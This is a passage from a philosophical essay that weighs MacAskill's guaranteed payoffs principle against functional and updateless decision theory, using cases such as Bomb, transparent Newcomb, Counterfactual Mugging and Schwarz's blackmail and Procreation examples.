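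Even for the woman who is awake, the reply shows only that the disposition was worth having. Showing that she should act on it takes a further premise. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that try to supply one. Some of them evaluate ways of deliberating instead of evaluating actions directly, and argue that it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it requires a choice against one's preferences. The essayist would reject this step, because he thinks decision theory is about which choices are sensible and the value of dispositions is a separate question. So people who dispute the guaranteed payoffs principle will dispute premise 1 for the same reason. The argument vividly illustrates a drawback of their view but gives them little new reason to abandon it.

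Some defenders say instead that the benefit goes to another version of the agent. If she can't tell whether she is a simulation, taking Left might save the real person $100. The essayist replies that one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent would know she isn't the simulation. Besides, a selfish simulation wouldn't care what the real person gets.

The LessWrong user dxu proposed a variant in answer to Schwarz's blackmail case. On this variant, someone being blackmailed might be hypothetical, existing only in the predictor's reasoning, and whether she pays determines whether she is real. Schwarz answered in 2020 that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He thought he understood dxu's point but found no argument that it matters to rational choice.

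### Whether it begs the question

The objection that the principle simply assumes CDT fails as it stands, because EDT satisfies the principle too, at least if the agent gives every available act some credence. But the principle could still beg the question against UDT, because CDT and EDT agents both evaluate their acts after updating on what they have seen, and UDT agents refuse to do that. Demski makes a similar point about MacAskill's phrase "maximises utility". He says the dispute is partly about what maximises utility, and a defender of FDT could reply that CDT and EDT agents are the ones who fail in Bomb, because they don't maximise expected utility by the prior.

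Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject a premise, so that alone can't make an argument question-begging. The principle needs support from outside the disputed cases, and it has some. When nobody has predicted anything, and a woman looks into two envelopes and sees that the larger amount is $50, everyone agrees that she should take the $50. But such cases equally support a narrower rule, that one should take the option with the highest known payoff unless the payoffs depend on a prediction of what one would do.

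MacAskill's rule is simpler, and he can fairly ask why a past prediction should matter to somebody who can see its result. A defender of FDT might answer that dominance also seemed to have no exceptions until people considered cases like the moviegoer and the extortionist. But the parallel isn't exact, because the moviegoer who follows dominance refuses to pay and so causes her windshield to be smashed, while an agent who takes both boxes after seeing the million causes herself no loss.

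### Conflicts with other plausible principles

MacAskill considers his principle a constraint on any plausible theory. In *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a defender of FDT replies that several principles look just as plausible and can't all be true. They include these three:

- **Statewise dominance.** If an agent would prefer B to A on learning which of several causally independent states obtains, whichever it is, she should prefer B already.
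- **The Guarantee Principle.** The agent should prefer a decision that guarantees her more to one that forces her to accept less. This is the defender's name for Spencer's Guaranteed Principle.
- **Causal/evidential dominance.** If she is certain of the outcome of each of two acts, both given that she performs it and as a matter of what it would cause, she should prefer the act with the better outcome.

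The last of these implies MacAskill's principle for any act to which the agent gives some credence. The defender adds two assumptions that few people question. The first is that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A. The second is that preferences are continuous, so if one outcome is worse than $35 and another is better, some gamble between them is exactly as good as $35.

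The conflict appears in a variant of Spencer's Two Rooms. Room 1 offers $35. Room 2 has an envelope with $40 and two closed boxes, one with $100 and one empty. If the predictor expects the agent to take the envelope, he tosses a coin to decide which box gets the $100. If he expects her to take a box, he puts the $100 in the other one. An even chance of $100 is worth more to her than $40, so by statewise dominance and transitivity she would take a box in Room 2, and would almost certainly get nothing. By causal/evidential dominance and continuity, $35 is better than a near certainty of nothing, so she enters Room 1. This breaks the Guarantee Principle, because she could have been sure of $40 in Room 2. CDT agents choose this way. EDT agents avoid breaking the principle by giving up statewise dominance, and FDT agents by giving up causal/evidential dominance.

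MacAskill also thinks that FDT's advice in Bomb is worse than anything critics have attributed to CDT or EDT. The defender answers by changing the prizes. In Room 1, the agent burns to death. In Room 2, the envelope holds a cookie, one box brings a year of torment followed by death, and the other brings many years of bliss. If the bliss lasts long enough, a CDT agent in Room 2 would gamble on a box and almost certainly get the torment. She foresees this and chooses Room 1, although she could have entered Room 2 and taken the envelope with the cookie. She therefore burns every time, whereas an FDT agent in Bomb almost never does.

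This is a good answer to the claim that only FDT gives horrifying advice, but it is a weaker argument against MacAskill's principle, because it shows that at least one plausible principle is false but not which one. FDT agents also sometimes violate statewise dominance. If the predictor forecast only what they would choose with box B closed, they take B alone, even though they would take both boxes if they learned what was inside.

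A causal decision theorist might say that the agent should resolve to take the envelope and then keep her resolution. But as the defender points out, keeping a resolution would also justify leaving the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem, which would mean giving up the principle that was supposed to count against FDT.

### Whether its followers end up poorer

People who follow the guaranteed payoffs principle can foresee that they will often have less money than people who don't. In the transparent Newcomb problem with a 99% accurate predictor, those who take both boxes whatever they see average $11,000, while those who leave the $1,000 when box B is full average about $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such results the main reason to accept FDT.

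Schwarz replies that the two groups faced different choices. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, only those who pay $1 escape ruin. FDT agents are richer on average because they see more full boxes and receive fewer letters. Spencer and Wells likewise attribute one-boxers' wealth to the rooms they choose in.

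But the predictor filled the box because of how FDT agents are disposed to choose, so they aren't in better rooms by luck. Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to count such effects if they result from the agent's own dispositions. He says the question is then what rule an engineer should build into an agent to give it the most utility over its lifetime. He doubts that FDT always wins even by that standard, since somebody might reward CDT agents and punish FDT agents. The 2026 essayist imagines a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

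In Schwarz's case Procreation, FDT also conflicts with the guaranteed payoffs principle, even though nobody rewards or punishes the agent. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT, he should have children. But he already exists and knows that he would be happier without children, so under the guaranteed payoffs principle, he should not have them. A man who follows CDT would have no children and a better life than one who follows FDT.

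A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that if every father in the line followed FDT and predicted his son perfectly, one could ask why any of them had children, and the story would go back without end. Schwarz replied that he meant the link between father and son to be only probable, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in that version.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma at hand. This excludes problems in which someone punishes agents simply for following a particular theory. But it is hard to say what "depends" means without favouring one of the theories. Causal decision theorists consider Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box the agent can't affect. Schwarz accepts that there is a reading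 of "depends" on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

Demski agrees that the paper should have defined fairness, and thinks one-player games provide a suitable setting. A game tree records what a player does at each point and what follows, so it cannot represent someone who rewards her for the theory she uses. This setting makes the claim that UDT does best precise, though Demski says it leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about mathematics. It also makes clear that "best" means having the highest expected payoff as calculated at the start of the game. A follower of the principle can concede that she does worse by that measure and ask why she should use it once the game is nearly over.

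### The comparison with a lost bet

Demski answers, in his comments on MacAskill's draft, by comparing the agent who takes Left and burns to a gambler who was right to bet at excellent odds but lost. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* presents a similar case, in which a person can bet on a fair coin, winning $100 on heads and losing $10 on tails. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so she should take it. It would be silly to object that the coin will land tails, so anyone who takes the bet loses every time.

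The objection fails because the gambler doesn't know how the coin will land when she accepts the bet. If she were offered the bet after seeing the coin land tails, she should decline. The agent in Bomb is in a similar position, because she sees the bomb before she chooses. A gambler who has already lost also has no decision left to make, whereas the agent in Bomb can still avoid burning by taking Right.

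A defender of FDT can improve the comparison by giving the gambler a debt that she still has to pay, as in the coin bet described earlier. A better-known example is Counterfactual Mugging, which *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* restates. A trustworthy predictor tells a woman that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, and he asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay on tails. If he is always right, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but once he asks, paying can only cost her $100.

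A gambler who has lost a bet but not yet paid can still choose whether to pay, and most people think she should. But their reasons are ordinary ones. She has usually given her word, the winner would be out of pocket if she didn't pay, and nobody would bet with her again. If she cares about these things, they belong in the outcomes, and the guaranteed payoffs principle allows her to pay. In Counterfactual Mugging, the agent never agreed to a bet, and refusing has no further consequences. It is much less obvious that the agent should pay, so an appeal to lost bets can't settle whether to do so.

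The agent's earlier and later views of the same act still conflict. The defender of FDT in *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* imagines a woman arguing with her future self the day before a transparent Newcomb problem. Today she wants her future self to take only box B, because that will make her a millionaire. Her future self says that the million is already there and that she wants the extra $1,000. The defender argues that they are the same person, so she shouldn't automatically favour the later view. The defender also argues that the earlier view makes her better off in general, whereas the later one has little in its favour except that it feels rational.

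This gives the later view too little weight, because the later self knows more. If a woman plans a picnic and wakes up to rain, nobody thinks her view from the day before should count equally. A UDT agent would also stay at home, since a good policy specifies what to do if it rains. But in that case the earlier self would have wanted the later self to use what she learned. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the earlier self wants the later self to see the million and disregard that information. Whether she should do so is still the question in dispute.

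### How agents come to face the problem

Demski's general reason for judging the agent from the start is that he requires every decision problem to come with a predictable way to put agents into it, which he calls the problem's *construction*. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor and her failure rate, and therefore all the occasions when an agent who would take Left finds no bomb. If MacAskill had described only a bomb in one box and a $100 charge for the other, a CDT or EDT agent would see no difference, but an FDT agent would take Right.

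Demski points out that the problem can be written as a Savage-style table of acts and states, but that format doesn't determine which table to use. If the table has a single column, for a bomb in Left, then Right is the better act. If the rows are policies and the columns are a correct and a mistaken prediction, then Left is better because a mistaken prediction has almost no probability.

A reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* used the demand for a construction to find a gap in MacAskill's story. Suppose that an agent resolves to take whichever box the predictor's note says she won't take. If the predictor always left an honest note, the predictor would be wrong about this agent every time and couldn't have a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion. Honest notes must therefore be extremely rare, or the failure rate must not apply to agents like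 her. The reader thinks FDT recommends Right in almost every way of filling in the details.

The Trilemma's version of Bomb, however, closes this gap. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do if there were a bomb and what she would do if there weren't, and he plants one unless she would take Left in both cases. She can't make these forecasts wrong by defying a note. Even with the problem fully specified, an FDT agent still takes Left and so breaks the guaranteed payoffs principle.

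To turn the demand into an objection, Demski needs his further claim that an agent's choice is only as good as her performance in the whole construction. MacAskill would say that this changes the subject from which act is right to which way of deciding is best. A similar view appears in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which developed FDT. One participant agrees that such problems need fuller specification, and guesses that game theorists would then get the right answer by their usual methods. He thinks people have trouble formalising problems that contain very good predictors, rather than having the wrong decision theory.

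*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 defence of FDT, also moves the dispute towards game theory. When a predictor acts on what somebody *would* do, the two are in effect playing a game, and the best strategy can look irrational in an unlikely branch. For example, a person who refuses all blackmail will seem foolish on the rare occasion when a threat arrives anyway. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, also from July 2026, proposes treating FDT as a theory of commitment. It quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of academics' lack of interest in these theories to a semantic disagreement about "what is the project of decision theory".

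The two sides disagree about what the agent should do in front of the boxes, so their dispute is not only semantic. Demski thinks she should leave the $1,000, and MacAskill thinks she should take it. The guaranteed payoffs principle covers any agent who is certain of the state, however her situation arose. A defender can therefore accept every detail of the construction and still say that the earlier stages have no bearing on her choice. Schwarz says this about blackmail. He finds it intuitive that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right, and he has found no convincing argument against this.

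### Theories that recommend their own replacement

Suppose a CDT agent learns today that she will face a transparent Newcomb problem next week, and that the predictor will study her tomorrow. If she could change her decision theory, she would adopt one that requires leaving the $1,000, because adopting it would cause the predictor to fill the box. Demski argues that CDT and EDT agents would both choose to follow FDT in many of the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, whereas an FDT agent would keep her own theory. He considers this asymmetry important. He holds that the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, and that the best policies should take the best acts.

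An agent who follows CDT would choose a theory that is not quite FDT because, as with Global CDT, she has no reason to change how she responds to predictions already made.

MacAskill denies that a theory of right action must recommend itself as a way of making decisions. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she will play better if she follows rules of thumb, such as keeping her queen back early in the game, than if she thinks only about checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by following simple rules than by calculating the effects of each act, and learning that utilitarianism is true might even make some people worse at doing good. MacAskill adds that nobody could run CDT, EDT or FDT all the time because the calculations would take far too long, so if theories were judged by how well they work as decision procedures, all three would do worse than a collection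 of rough heuristics.

These examples show that a correct standard can be a poor guide for people with limited time and ability. The CDT agent's difficulty is different, because she would want to change her theory even if she could calculate perfectly. But a perfect FDT agent would sometimes want to change hers too, as in MacAskill's imagined world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake. A commenter on Schwarz's post thinks cases like this can't count against FDT, since no theory could protect its followers from someone determined to punish them for following it. If so, CDT and EDT can't be faulted merely for sometimes implying that their followers should abandon them. A defender of FDT has to say that predictors who respond to an agent's choices are fair and that people who punish her theory are not, which brings back the dispute about fairness.

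The guaranteed payoffs principle doesn't give conflicting advice about any single decision. Next week, when the CDT agent can see the million, the principle requires her to take both boxes. Today she is choosing which theory to follow and doesn't know what the boxes will hold, so the principle doesn't apply. Some people still find it unacceptable that she should want to make herself choose wrongly. A reader of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* insists on definitively ruling out a more elegant understanding of rationality before conceding that people should force their future selves to be irrational. Hoping for a better theory is reasonable, but it gives someone who finds the principle obvious no reason to abandon it.

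Schwarz reached a similar impasse with the commenter on his blog in January 2019. He agreed that, averaged over a population, purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about", and by that test the CDT agents generally do better. But he admitted he couldn't prove that this test was more adequate. He had likewise written in his original post about paying a blackmailer $1 that neither side can prove its judgement "from neutral premises".
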